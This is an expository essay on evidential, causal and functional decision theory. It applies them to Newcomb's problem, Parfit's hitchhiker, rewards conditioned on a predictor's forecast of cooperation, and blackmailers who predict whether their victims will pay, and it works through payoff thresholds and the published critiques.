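# Promises and threats made through a predictor: when they make cooperation rational

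## The problem and the decision theories that disagree about it

People often try to win cooperation by attaching a reward or punishment to it, as when an employer offers a bonus or a kidnapper demands a ransom. Decision theorists also study cases in which the reward or punishment depends on a prediction of what the other party will choose. Because the prediction can come before the choice, the reward may already be in place, or already lost, while the person who would receive it is still deciding. Philosophers disagree about whether it is then rational to cooperate because they disagree about what makes any choice rational.

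Suppose that someone has power over whether another person will live again after death, and wants that person's help now. Call the party with the power the proposer and the other party the target. The proposer announces that it will revive only those who cooperate, or those who it predicts will cooperate. Revival is worth $1,000,000 to the target, and cooperating costs the target $1,000. (The dollars only measure how much the target cares about each outcome.)

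Whether the target should cooperate and whether the proposer would keep its word are separate questions. By the time revival falls due, the proposer already has whatever help it is going to get, and reviving people may take a lot of resources. A target could have excellent reason to deal with a proposer who was sure to follow through, yet doubt that this one will. Game theorists call a promise or threat credible when the other side has good reason to expect its maker to carry it out. For now, we assume that this promise is credible.

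If the proposer waits to see whether the target helps, there is little to disagree about, because a target that helps gives up $1,000 and gets $1,000,000. The disagreement starts when the proposer relies on a forecast and makes irrevocable arrangements before the target decides. The target's help then doesn't cause the revival and is only a sign that the proposer predicted that help. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) uses the same two sums in a closely related case, Parfit's hitchhiker, in which a driver rescues a traveler dying in the desert only if she predicts that the traveler will pay her afterward. All such cases descend from Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about boxes.

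### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the puzzle, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. A chooser faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box or take both. A predictor with a very good record has already forecast her choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it predicted she would take only that box, and left the box empty if it predicted she would take both. She knows all this but not what the predictor forecast.

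| | Predictor foresaw one box | Predictor foresaw both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Taking one box corresponds to cooperating, since the chooser gives up a sure $1,000. Subtracting $1,000 from every entry in the table gives the target's payoffs in the revival example, where the proposer acts on its forecast.

The argument for taking both boxes is that, whatever the predictor foresaw, doing so pays $1,000 more than taking only the opaque box, so taking both "dominates" taking one. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* illustrates this with a hypothetical friend who has seen inside the opaque box and will signal which choice is better for the chooser. The friend will signal "both" whether the box is empty or full, so the chooser knows the advice before she gets it, and it would be odd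 to ignore the advice of a friend who has all the facts.

The argument for taking one box uses expected utility, which is the average value of an act's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The usual rule is to choose the act with the highest expected utility. When the predictor is nearly always right, people who take one box nearly always leave with a million, and people who take both nearly always leave with a thousand. If the probabilities match those frequencies, taking one box has a much higher expected utility.

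Dominance reasoning can go wrong. In Schwarz's chapter, a student reasons that she shouldn't study for her exam because, whether she passes or fails, she would have had more fun not studying. But she has a 90 percent chance of passing if she studies and a 20 percent chance if she doesn't. Given those probabilities, studying has an expected value of 0.1 on the chapter's scale, while not studying has an expected value of −0.6. Her error was to treat passing as independent of her choice. Does someone who takes both of Newcomb's boxes make the same error?

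Whether dominance reasoning applies depends on what it means for the columns of the payoff table to be "independent" of the acts. Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, redraw the table with the columns "predictor is correct" and "predictor is mistaken". Taking one box then pays $1,000,000 or nothing, taking both pays $1,000 or $1,001,000, and neither choice dominates. These columns are probabilistically independent of the acts, because the predictor is equally likely to be correct whichever act the chooser picks. But they depend causally on the acts, because the box is already filled or empty and her choice makes the predictor correct or mistaken. If the columns instead list what the predictor foresaw, she can't affect what it foresaw, but her choice is strong evidence about it. According to Schwarz's chapter, the whole dispute is about which kind of independence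 the columns need. Evidential theorists want probabilistic independence, and causal theorists want causal independence.

The puzzle also needs some further conditions before the two arguments properly conflict. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, lists thirteen, including that nothing the chooser knows about herself should change her estimate of the predictor's accuracy, given what she chooses. Neal discusses a published vignette that violates this condition. A contestant knows that the predictor asked her only whether she was a graduate student in philosophy, and that such students overwhelmingly favor both boxes. She can work out before she chooses that the opaque box is empty, and most people on either side of the debate would then have her take the $1,000. A target who learned the basis of the proposer's forecast could be in the same position.

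People still disagree under these conditions. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, 39 percent favored taking both boxes and 31 percent favored taking only one.

### Three rules for choosing

Evidential decision theory (EDT) turns the argument for one box into a general rule: choose the act that it would be the best news to learn you had chosen. Write U for utility, A for the act and a for one of the available options. The rule is then to choose the a that maximizes

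E(U | A = a),

the expected utility given that the act is a. Causal decision theory (CDT) generalizes the argument for both boxes. Its rule is to choose the act whose effects are best in expectation, holding fixed whatever the act cannot affect. In symbols, choose the a that maximizes

E(U | do(A = a)).

The do( ) notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causation. It stands for an intervention that sets the act to a from outside and changes only the act and its effects. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, defines both theories in nearly this notation. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, uses an older formulation, in which both theories average over states of the world, such as the box being full or empty. EDT weights each state by its probability given the act, while CDT uses the state's unconditional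 probability. The causal theorist's complaint, in the terms of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, is that an act can be "auspicious", a sign of good things, without being "efficacious".

Yudkowsky and Soares, then both at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed functional decision theory (FDT) as a third option. Its rule is to choose the output of your decision procedure that would be best, counting the effect of that output on every accurate prediction of the procedure. Let F be the chooser's decision procedure and x whatever she has observed. The rule, in slightly simplified notation, is to choose the a that maximizes

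E(U | do(F(x) = a)).

FDT intervenes on the procedure that produces the act, whereas CDT intervenes on the physical act. Yudkowsky and Soares explain the idea with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both working out 6288 + 1048. Neither affects the other, but anyone who imagines the sum coming out differently would imagine it changing on both screens. An accurate predictor holds a model of the chooser's procedure, so when the chooser imagines her procedure outputting "both boxes", she should imagine the model outputting it too. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020, *The Journal of Philosophy*) defends the theory. FDT also treats observations differently from CDT, because its formula takes the observation x as an input to the procedure and not as a fact to condition on. This matters a great deal to someone who already has the reward, but not to someone who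 has yet to see inside the opaque box.

If the predictor is right 99 percent of the time, a follower of EDT expects 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000 from taking one box and 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000 from taking both. She takes one box, as she would at any accuracy above 50.05 percent. A follower of FDT gets the same two figures. A follower of CDT starts from some probability p that the opaque box is full, which her choice cannot change.

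| Theory | Value of one box | Value of both boxes | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | $990,000 | $11,000 | One box |
| CDT | p × $1,000,000 | p × $1,000,000 + $1,000 | Both boxes |
| FDT | $990,000 | $11,000 | One box |

(Yudkowsky and Soares misprint EDT's first figure as $999,000. The probability of 0.99 that they give beside it yields $990,000, which is also the figure they print for FDT.)

EDT and FDT agree here for different reasons, and they disagree in the smoking lesion problem. Suppose smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes both a love of smoking and, nearly always, a fatal cancer. A follower of EDT with no other evidence about whether she has the lesion would refuse to smoke, because smoking would be strong evidence that she has it. A follower of CDT would smoke, because abstaining doesn't prevent the cancer. A follower of FDT would also smoke, because the lesion contains no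 model of her reasoning and reaching a different conclusion wouldn't change it. A proposer that predicts by modeling the target therefore gives a follower of FDT a reason to cooperate, but one that relies only on a trait correlated with cooperation may not, however accurate its past predictions.

None of the three verdicts on Newcomb's problem is quite as firm as the table suggests. Some evidential theorists have argued that a sufficiently reflective chooser would take both boxes. They reason that the predictor must be relying on her beliefs and desires. Once she has noticed what those are, her act gives her no further evidence about what is in the box, and EDT's calculation becomes the same as CDT's. Huttegger reports a difficulty that the philosopher Brian Skyrms found with this argument. On a natural model of deliberation, the chooser's deliberation can settle while she still leans toward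 taking one box. Huttegger builds other models in which she does end up taking both, but only if she expects to be fully effective in carrying out her decisions.

CDT's verdict depends on how the predictor works. Neal defends taking both boxes against any predictor that could exist today, such as one that exploits statistical differences between kinds of people. But Neal thinks a near-perfect predictor would have to simulate the chooser's thoughts, and that the simulation might be conscious. A chooser who cannot tell whether she is the original or the simulation has a causal reason to take one box, because if she is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to fill it. If she considers the two equally likely and cares about the original's winnings as her own, taking one box gives her a 50% chance of causing a $1,000,000 gain and a 50% chance of forgoing $1,000.

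FDT has a more basic difficulty. If a procedure outputs "one box" on a given input, it does so as a matter of logic, so asking what would follow if it had output "both boxes" is like asking what would follow if 6288 + 1048 were not 7336. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that there is no satisfactory account of such reasoning, and they call this FDT's main drawback relative to CDT. Their formula requires specifying what depends on the procedure's output, and they have no general method for doing so. This is easy to do by hand in Newcomb's problem, but it would not be with a real proposer, whose forecast might rest partly on a model of the target and partly on gossip. Many academic philosophers remain unpersuaded. Schwarz published a referee's report in *On Functional Decision Theory* arguing that the account is wrong, and William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* is also largely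 negative.

The higher winnings of people who take one box also don't settle the dispute, since causal theorists reply that the predictor is rewarding irrationality. Sjölander does make the comparison precise by asking how much people would win on average if a policymaker could get everyone to follow a given theory. With these prizes, CDT beats EDT on that measure only if adopting it raises the chance of a two-box prediction by less than one in a thousand. If the predictor is even slightly good at detecting how people reason, a population of EDT followers ends up richer.

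### A predictor with something to gain

Newcomb's predictor wants nothing from the chooser and fills the box by a rule stipulated in the puzzle. One of Neal's conditions is that the chooser does not care about the predictor's wealth or any later round. Unlike the predictor, a bargaining proposer wants the target's help and sets its condition to get it.

So the target can't assume that the proposer will follow the rule. Suppose the target assigns probability q to the proposer acting on its forecast as announced, and thinks that otherwise the forecast won't affect who is revived. At 99 percent accuracy, a target who follows EDT or FDT counts cooperation as adding 0.98 × q to the chance of revival, which is worth $980,000 × q. Cooperating costs $1,000, so a prize this large makes it worthwhile at any q above roughly one in a thousand.

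The proposer also has a reason to raise the price. The $1,000 in Newcomb's problem is fixed, but a proposer picks its own figure, and a target who trusted it completely and compared only these two options would pay anything up to $980,000. A target's disposition can therefore affect what is demanded, or whether anyone makes a demand at all, which matters most when the proposer is a blackmailer. A target who follows CDT won't pay even one dollar once the forecast has been made and the arrangements are final, so a proposer who expects to meet such targets has to arrange things so that cooperating still affects whether they live again.

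## How the timing of a conditional reward changes the answer

A proposer that offers revival in exchange for help can time the revival in different ways. It can wait for the target's help and then revive whoever gave it. It can decide beforehand whom to revive, using a forecast that it keeps secret. Or it can revive the target first because it predicts that the target will help afterward. Help costs $1,000 and revival is worth $1,000,000 in every case, but the three decision theories all agree only when the proposer waits.

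The table shows what followers of each theory do if they trust the proposer completely, with their average payoffs in brackets. Forecasts are 99 percent accurate for both cooperators and refusers.

| Timing | CDT | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| The proposer sees the help, then revives | Cooperate ($999,000) | Cooperate ($999,000) | Cooperate ($999,000) |
| The proposer acts on a hidden forecast | Refuse ($10,000) | Cooperate ($989,000) | Cooperate ($989,000) |
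| The proposer revives first, on a forecast of payment | Refuse ($10,000) | Refuse ($10,000) | Pay ($989,010) |

When there is a forecast, refusers average $10,000 because the proposer mistakes one in a hundred of them for a cooperator and revives it without getting anything in return.

### Rewarding help the proposer has seen

Suppose the proposer waits. Let h be the target's chance of revival if it helps and n its chance if it doesn't. Helping is worth h × $1,000,000 − $1,000 and refusing is worth n × $1,000,000, so the target should help when

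h − n > 0.001.

Helping has to raise the chance of revival by more than a tenth of a percentage point. This depends on n, the chance of revival without help, as well as on h. The target has no reason to help a soft-hearted proposer who would end up reviving everyone, or a dishonest one who would revive nobody, because helping wouldn't change the chance of revival. If the target's help makes a difference only when the proposer keeps its word, then h − n equals q, the probability the target assigns to the proposer doing so. The required q is higher when revival is worth less to the target. If it were worth only $10,000, q would have to exceed 10 percent.

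The target's decision theory makes no difference here. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that CDT, EDT and FDT give the same results whenever the act causes everything that correlates with it. Doubts about whether the proposer will keep its word lower q equally for followers of all three.

### Acting on a hidden forecast

Now suppose the proposer forecasts the target's choice, makes arrangements that it can't undo, and doesn't reveal them. This is Newcomb's problem with revival in the opaque box. If the forecast is right with probability p whichever way the target chooses, a follower of EDT values cooperating at p × $1,000,000 − $1,000 and refusing at (1 − p) × $1,000,000. Cooperating comes out ahead when

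(2p − 1) × $1,000,000 > $1,000,

which means when p is above 50.05 percent. A follower of FDT has the same threshold, provided the forecast comes from a model of its reasoning. A follower of CDT refuses however good the forecaster is.

The accuracy threshold for taking one box is low. Nozick presumed that if the predictor were right only 60 percent of the time, everyone would take both boxes. Neal disagrees and thinks many people would take only one. A consistent follower of EDT would, since at 60 percent accuracy taking one box is still worth $199,000 more than taking both. The threshold also depends on the stakes, rising to 55 percent when the prize is only ten times the cost.

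A good track record can mislead the target about p. If 99 in 100 targets cooperate, a proposer who predicts cooperation for everybody will be right 99 percent of the time, yet refusing would be no evidence of having missed out on revival. The philosopher David Lewis avoids this problem in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981) by comparing the probability of the million given each choice. EDT recommends taking one box when the million is more probable given that choice than given the choice of both boxes, by more than 0.001, which is the condition h − n > 0.001 again. Followers of EDT count the whole gap even when it comes from evidence alone, whereas followers of CDT count only what their act causes, which here is zero.

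The target may also doubt that the predictor's track record applies to it. Neal observes that if a predictor is 90 percent accurate, someone with an unusual characteristic might think she belongs to a small group whose choices it can't predict. That is much harder to believe if the predictor is 99.99 percent accurate.

The date of the forecast doesn't matter in itself. In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979), Lewis allows the predictive process to run "before, during, or after my choice". An analyst might forecast the target's choice a week after the target made it, working from old letters and without learning what the target chose. The choice still has no effect on the forecast, so the theories disagree just as they would if the analyst had made the forecast a week before the choice.

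### Reviving the target first

If the proposer revives the target first, the proposer risks a broken promise, because it has already delivered and has no way to collect the $1,000.

The standard version of this case is Parfit's hitchhiker, in which a traveler is dying in the desert. A driver offers her a ride to the city in return for $1,000 from an ATM there. The driver can't enforce the deal but detects lies with 99 percent accuracy. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* assumes that the driver is entirely selfish and that the traveler attaches no value to keeping promises as such. The second assumption matters because a traveler who would give more than $1,000 to keep her word should pay according to all three theories.

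Once she is in the city, a follower of CDT sees that paying can't affect a rescue that has already happened. A follower of EDT agrees. She knows she is safe, so paying wouldn't be a sign of anything good, and if she caught herself refusing she would conclude that the driver had misread her face. If travelers of either kind can foresee this, they can't sincerely promise to pay, and the driver leaves them in the desert. (A less reflective traveler might promise in good faith, get her ride, and only discover at the ATM that she has no reason to pay. A lie detector catches insincerity, which isn't quite the same as predicting behavior.)

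A follower of FDT asks what its decision procedure should output on the input "I have already been revived". If the output is "pay", an accurate proposer very probably revives it, for an expected result of 0.99 × $999,000 = $989,010. If the output is "refuse", the proposer very probably leaves it dead, for an expected result of 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000. So it pays even though it knows it is alive, and it would do so at any accuracy above about 50.025 percent. This threshold is slightly lower than for a hidden forecast because a target whom the proposer wrongly leaves dead never has to pay.

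Gary Drescher's transparent Newcomb problem has the same structure. The chooser can see into both boxes, and the predictor has put $1,000,000 in the second only if it predicted that she would leave the $1,000 in the first on seeing both boxes full. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) and Yudkowsky and Soares treat the two problems as equivalent. A chooser who sees both boxes full is certain to get $1,001,000 if she takes both and $1,000,000 if she takes only the second. According to Neal, defenders of EDT and CDT widely agree that she should take the larger sum. FDT recommends leaving the $1,000.

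Many people still feel that the hitchhiker ought to pay. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that this is an effect of framing, since her story makes death vivid while the other makes the money vivid, and she would also be betraying someone who saved her life. They conclude that nobody should put much faith in intuitions about either case. That seems fair, but it doesn't favor paying. Someone could equally conclude that keeping the money is rational in both cases, though shabby in the hitchhiker's.

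Their positive case appeals to results, since almost no one who would take both boxes on seeing the million ever sees it. They add that a follower of EDT would pay for a blindfold, because seeing the million would lead her to take both boxes, and that it is strange for a rational person to pay to avoid true and relevant information.

### Acts, policies and causal graphs

Followers of EDT and FDT both cooperate when the forecast is hidden, but they act differently once the target is alive. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, trace the difference to whether a chooser takes account of what she has observed. They compare six theories. These are an evidential, a causal and a functional rule, each in an ordinary version that conditions on the chooser's observations and an updateless version that doesn't. An updateless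 chooser follows the policy that looked best before she saw the present evidence, even if that evidence now favors another act. When the boxes are transparent, all three ordinary versions recommend taking both, and all three updateless versions recommend taking one.

FDT, as Yudkowsky and Soares define it, is updateless. MacDermott and colleagues find that its followers leave the $1,000 because of this updatelessness, not because of FDT's unusual notion of dependence. Even an updateless follower of CDT would leave it. MacDermott and colleagues also think updateless EDT, which requires only observed correlations, is probably an adequate substitute for FDT.

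An updateless follower of CDT would also cooperate when the forecast is hidden, as the paper's causal graphs show. In a causal graph, each variable is a point, and arrows run from causes to their effects. These graphs include the chooser's decision rule as well as the act, with arrows from the rule to both the act and the prediction. An ordinary follower of CDT intervenes on the act, which doesn't change the prediction, while an updateless follower intervenes on the rule, which changes both the act and the prediction by ordinary physical causation.

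The dispute between CDT and EDT therefore matters in the revival example only when the forecast is hidden, and even then only for targets who evaluate single acts rather than whole policies. When the proposer waits to see the help, helping is evidence only of what it causes, so the two theories agree. When the proposer revives the target first, the target already knows the result, so helping can neither cause the revival nor provide new evidence of it. A target who reasons from what it knows then has nothing to gain by helping under either theory. It can find a reason to help only if it asks which policy would have been best before it knew.

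The answer depends heavily on whether the target's rule causally affects the prediction. MacDermott and colleagues illustrate this with a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The players are twins with identical source code. In a physical graph, that shared code is a common cause of both twins' rules, so changing one twin's rule doesn't change the other's. An updateless follower of CDT therefore defects, while a follower of FDT cooperates because she treats her twin's rule as a logical consequence of her own. Similarly, if a proposer based its forecast only on the target's upbringing, and not on how the target now makes decisions, an updateless follower of CDT would have no reason to cooperate.

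The graphs also expose a flaw in some versions of the transparent problem. Suppose the predictor tries to match the chooser's act, and she resolves to take one box if and only if the million is missing. Then the predictor is bound to be wrong, however accurate it is supposed to be. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by having it forecast what she would do if she saw the full box. In the revival example, the forecast similarly has to be about what the target would do if revived. Otherwise, a proposer who forecasts that the target won't pay, and so leaves it dead, could never turn out to have been wrong.

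### "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?"

In the table, followers of EDT average $989,000 when the forecast is hidden, and followers of CDT average $10,000. Both groups can work out these figures in advance, so it seems odd to call the richer group irrational.

Lewis, who would take both boxes himself, replies that two-boxers never had any choice about having a million, because there was no million to be had when they chose; "the riches were reserved for the irrational". He prefers to say that the predictor "pre-rewarded" irrationality, since the irrational choice doesn't cause the reward. Yudkowsky and Soares attribute a similar defense to James Joyce's 1999 book on CDT. In their summary, taking one box is irrational, like refusing to smoke in the smoking lesion problem, because neither act can change what is already in place.

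Schwarz illustrates the reply with a dinner for decision theorists. Guests with a record of endorsing CDT choose from a five-star menu, and guests with a record of endorsing EDT choose between rotten rat meat and stale bread. The first group eats better, but that doesn't show that CDT is correct. He argues that comparing results is informative only if everyone faces the same choice.

Yudkowsky and Soares agree that some problems are unfair in this way, and they construct one in which a predictor pays only people who always pick the alphabetically first option. But they deny that Newcomb's problem is one of them, because its predictor rewards acts regardless of the procedure behind them. In the revival example, a proposer who revived only professed followers of EDT would be rewarding a procedure, and a follower of CDT could do nothing about it. A proposer who revives predicted cooperators,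 by contrast, will revive anyone who cooperates predictably, whatever their reason.

This answers the dinner party case, but it doesn't refute the causal theorist. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no formal definition of a fair problem. They also hold that people have control over what they do even if they have no control over which procedure they follow. A causal theorist can accept that and still point out that nobody has control, at the moment of choice, over what a predictor foresaw yesterday. The two sides disagree about whether a person's control over her act extends to accurate predictions of it.

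Lewis calls the argument a standoff. He argues that a predictor cannot switch to openly rewarding whatever choice EDT condemns. If EDT condemned taking one box, the predictor would leave a million for people it expected to take one box. Taking one box would then be excellent news, so EDT would recommend it, which is a contradiction. Supposing that EDT condemns taking both boxes leads to the same kind of contradiction. A defender of EDT therefore never has to admit that a predictor could make EDT's followers poor by an announced scheme, and can consistently keep treating riches as a sign of rationality.

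Lewis's argument assumes that the chooser can't see the money. When the boxes are transparent, a predictor can leave followers of EDT poor. Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* presents this in a conversation between Erica, who took one opaque box, and Chloe, who took both. Chloe protests that "you had more money in front of you", and when Erica is unmoved, reminds her of an earlier game with transparent boxes. MacDermott and colleagues apply the taunt to both older theories, EDT and CDT. They calculate that followers of either theory expect $11,000 from the transparent game, but would expect $990,010 if they could bind themselves in advance to leave the $1,000. Anyone who thinks the taunt refutes CDT should probably think it refutes ordinary EDT as well.

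Whether EDT's followers would be richer with a hidden forecast depends on what the predictor looks at. Sjölander draws an arrow from a person's decision theory to the prediction because the predictor may pick up things the theory might influence, such as eye movements, body language and brain activity. If the predictor uses only age, sex and education, that arrow disappears. Training everyone in EDT would then leave the forecasts unchanged, and each person would give up $1,000 for nothing. If a person's theory completely determines the prediction, the same training leaves each person $999,000 better off than training in CDT would.

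Both cases fit the usual description of a highly accurate predictor, because age and education may predict choices very well until somebody intervenes. A target that hears only that the proposer's forecasts are usually right can't tell which kind of predictor it faces. Sjölander's measure applies to policies for a population, so a causal theorist can accept it and still take both boxes.

### Binding oneself in advance

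CDT's advice changes if the target learns of the scheme before the proposer makes its forecast. Suppose the target can then deposit $2,000 with a friend who will return the money only if the target cooperates. Refusing would now save $1,000 but lose $2,000, so a follower of CDT will cooperate, and a competent forecaster will predict this. The deposit therefore causes a favorable forecast, and at 99 percent accuracy it raises the target's expected result from $10,000 to $989,000. A follower of CDT should be willing to pay almost $979,000 for the arrangement.

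A target who follows CDT and hears about the scheme an hour after the forecast would turn down the same arrangement even if it were free, because the deposit could no longer influence the forecast and would only commit the target to losing $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares describe the general pattern, which is that under CDT, an agent should stop using CDT for predictions still to come but keep using it for those already made. Without a deposit or something like it, resolving to cooperate may not be enough, because a follower of CDT will see no reason to keep the resolution after the forecast, and a good forecaster will expect that.

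A follower of EDT can commit later. Until it learns the result, committing is still evidence that the proposer has made a favorable prediction. It must commit before it learns that it is alive or sees what is in the boxes. *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem* notes that, before then, it needs to fully understand the situation and have an opportunity to commit. A follower of FDT doesn't need to commit, because it already acts the way it would have wanted to commit to acting.

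Yudkowsky and Soares turn this into an argument against the older theories. If it is rational to commit to an act, they say, it should also be rational to behave predictably as though one had committed. They find it suspicious that CDT advises its followers to abandon it at the first opportunity. Some causal theorists, including Joyce, accept this inconsistency over time as rational. Their view is defensible, because making a deposit before the forecast changes the forecast, whereas acting later as if one had made a deposit changes nothing. But they still lose out in practice when they hear about a scheme too late.

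The proposer also loses help that it could have had. If it expects to deal with CDT agents and can't wait until it sees whether they help, it should announce its terms before making any forecast and give them time to commit to helping.

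## Whether to pay a blackmailer who predicted you would pay

When a proposer rewards predicted cooperation, the target does best if the proposer expects it to cooperate. With blackmail, the target does best if the blackmailer expects it to refuse, because a blackmailer who would rather not carry out her threat has no reason to threaten a target she predicts will refuse. It is harder to say what the target should do if she threatens it anyway. By then she has already made her prediction, just as the proposer has when a target that is already alive must decide whether to pay for its revival.

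### A program that only payment can stop

In a case Yudkowsky and Soares call mechanical blackmail, a blackmailer has information that would do $1,000,000 of damage each to the target and to herself if it became public. She has written a program that will publish it unless the target pays her $1,000 within 24 hours, and she can't stop the program once it is running. She can predict the target perfectly. Since publication would hurt her too, she runs the program only if she predicts that the target will pay on receiving her blackmail letter. The question is whether the target should pay once the letter arrives.

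A follower of CDT pays, because paying costs $1,000 and refusing costs $1,000,000. A follower of EDT also pays, because it already knows from the letter that the program is running, so refusing wouldn't be a sign that it had escaped the threat. The blackmailer can work out that both will pay, so she knows it is safe to threaten them. The two theories disagree about another scheme, XOR blackmail, in which only followers of EDT pay.

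Both would have been better off if they were disposed to refuse, and both can see this in advance. If they expect to be blackmailed, they would pay up to $1,000 beforehand for a device that made it impossible to give in, since a perfect predictor would then leave them alone. After the blackmail letter arrives, neither would take the device even if it were free.

A follower of FDT refuses to pay without needing a commitment device. It asks what its decision procedure should output on the input "the letter has arrived". If the output is "pay", the blackmailer runs the program and the target loses $1,000. If the output is "refuse", a letter would cost the target $1,000,000, but the blackmailer foresees the refusal and sends none, so the target loses nothing. A follower of FDT would therefore refuse even with the letter in hand, although a perfect predictor would never have sent it one. Yudkowsky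 and Soares accept this oddity. On their theory, a chooser should allow that if it acted differently, it might have observed something different.

In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) had earlier described a case with much larger sums, which they call counterfactual blackmail. An AI system has made a fortune on the stock market. A researcher has its source code and so can predict it perfectly. The researcher has built a virus that would crash the market, losing the researcher and the system at least $150 million each. Once released, the virus lies dormant for a day, then activates unless the system has wired the researcher $100 million. The researcher is very averse to risk and releases the virus only when quite sure the system will pay.

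CDT again recommends paying, because $100 million is less than $150 million. But CDT recommends that anyone building an agent for this situation build one that refuses. Soares and Fallenstein want a theory that gives the agent and its builder the same answer. They propose "policy selection", the updateless kind of choice that MacDermott and colleagues found to explain FDT's verdict on transparent boxes. An updateless follower of CDT would also refuse to pay the researcher.

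### When the blackmailer can be wrong

No real blackmailer predicts perfectly, so a target that refuses will occasionally get a letter by mistake. Let D be the demand, H the harm, and f the false alarm rate, which is the chance that the blackmailer wrongly predicts that a target who would refuse will pay. If she never overlooks a target who would pay, a policy of paying costs D and a policy of refusing costs f × H on average. Refusing is the better policy when

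f < D / H.

In mechanical blackmail, the threshold is $1,000 / $1,000,000, or 0.1 percent. In counterfactual blackmail, it is $100 million / $150 million, or about 67 percent. The AI system should refuse even if the researcher would wrongly release the virus against half of all refusers, since it would lose $75 million on average by refusing and $100 million by paying.

Yudkowsky and Soares give two examples of the rule without stating it. With a false alarm rate of 0.09 percent, a refuser loses $900 on average, so a follower of FDT refuses. They then say that the follower would pay if the rate were 0.011 percent, which can't be right, because the expected loss would be only $110. They probably meant 0.11 percent, which gives $1,100.

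The false alarm rate has to cover every way a refuser could get a letter, including from blackmailers who threaten people regardless of any forecast. In mechanical blackmail, then, the target needs to be more than 99.9 percent sure that a policy of refusing would prevent the letter, and it is hard to be that sure about a stranger. The rule also assumes that the demand is fixed. If a blackmailer had a false alarm rate of 0.09 percent and knew that the target followed the rule, he could demand $899 and the target would pay.

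A blackmailer who would suffer as much as her victim if she carried out her threat has to predict well to make a profit. She gains $1,000 from everyone who pays and loses $1,000,000 each time she threatens a refuser by mistake. If half of her potential victims would pay and half would refuse, she makes money only when she threatens fewer than 0.1 percent of the refusers, which is exactly when refusing is the better policy. If nearly everyone would pay, she can profit with much less accurate predictions, and the few who refuse may do worse than those who pay.

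### Paying a dollar to avoid ruin

Schwarz thinks FDT's advice to refuse in such cases is insane. He imagines someone who can keep a ruinous indiscretion secret by paying a blackmailer $1, once. The blackmailer is extremely reliable at predicting people but not infallible, and the victim is certain never to be in a similar position again, so refusing can't deter anyone. Defenders of FDT argue that people who refuse are unlikely to be blackmailed. Schwarz replies: "You are being blackmailed. Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." He admits that this isn't much of an objection, since neither side can prove its judgment from premises the other accepts.

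Schwarz's example requires an extremely reliable blackmailer. If the victim values avoiding ruin at $1,000,000, the threshold is $1 / $1,000,000, so a follower of FDT refuses only if the blackmailer mistakenly threatens fewer than one in a million of the people who would refuse. If the blackmailer makes that mistake once in 100,000 cases, refusing costs $10 on average, and a follower of FDT pays the dollar. When a commenter made a similar point in 2022, Schwarz granted that FDT may recommend paying, depending on how fallible the blackmailer is, but noted that it still recommends refusing at some level of reliability. That is enough for an objection in principle. But paying may seem obviously right because we imagine an ordinary blackmailer, whom followers of FDT would pay too.

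Schwarz also questions whether followers of FDT do better, because the answer depends on which situations are compared. Suppose 10,000 people have a policy of paying in mechanical blackmail, another 10,000 have a policy of refusing, and the false alarm rate is 0.09 percent.

| Policy | People who get a letter | Loss for each of them | Average loss across all 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 10,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
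| Refuse | 9 | $1,000,000 | $900 |

People who would refuse to pay do better overall than people who would pay, but among those who have received a blackmail letter, the payers do far better. Schwarz accepts that the first comparison makes sense for an engineer who wants to build an agent that does well over its lifetime. To test a decision theory, though, he prefers to compare how well people do across a wide range of choices, however those choices came about, and by that measure CDT generally does best.

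Schwarz argues that the engineer's comparison doesn't quite match FDT, because it counts the effects of one agent's dispositions, whereas FDT counts whatever would follow if the theory gave a different output to everyone who ever used it. In his example, a man is deciding whether to have children, who he knows would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. Had FDT recommended against children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. FDT therefore tells him to have children, and he ends up worse off than a follower of CDT would. Some commenters object that the father can't have faced the same choice unless his own existence depended on the grandfather's choice, and so on through earlier generations. Schwarz answers that he never said the father faced the same choice, only that the man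 has reason to think so.

### Refusing out of pride

A follower of CDT may be able to resist blackmail by caring about not giving in. Schwarz describes a blackmailer, Stormy, who knows about an indiscretion of Donald's. If he defies her, both his secret and her blackmail come out, and both of them suffer. If Donald cares only about his reputation, he pays. But if he is proud and would rather they both suffer than give in, CDT recommends refusing. If Stormy knows this, she has no reason to threaten him. Schwarz says that if he wanted to design a successful agent for a world like ours, he would build a follower of CDT who cares what happens to others. He also suggests that evolution could have produced people who resist blackmail without favoring irrational choices.

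The pride has to be strong enough that giving in feels worse than losing $999,000 in mechanical blackmail, or $50 million for the AI system in counterfactual blackmail. Pride also doesn't vary with the false alarm rate. A follower of FDT starts paying when the rate passes 0.1 percent, but a target proud enough to refuse at 0.09 percent will still refuse at 20 percent, when refusing costs it $200,000 on average. The advantage of pride is that a target who gets a letter by mistake and refuses is doing what it most wants to do, so it isn't strange to call the refusal rational.

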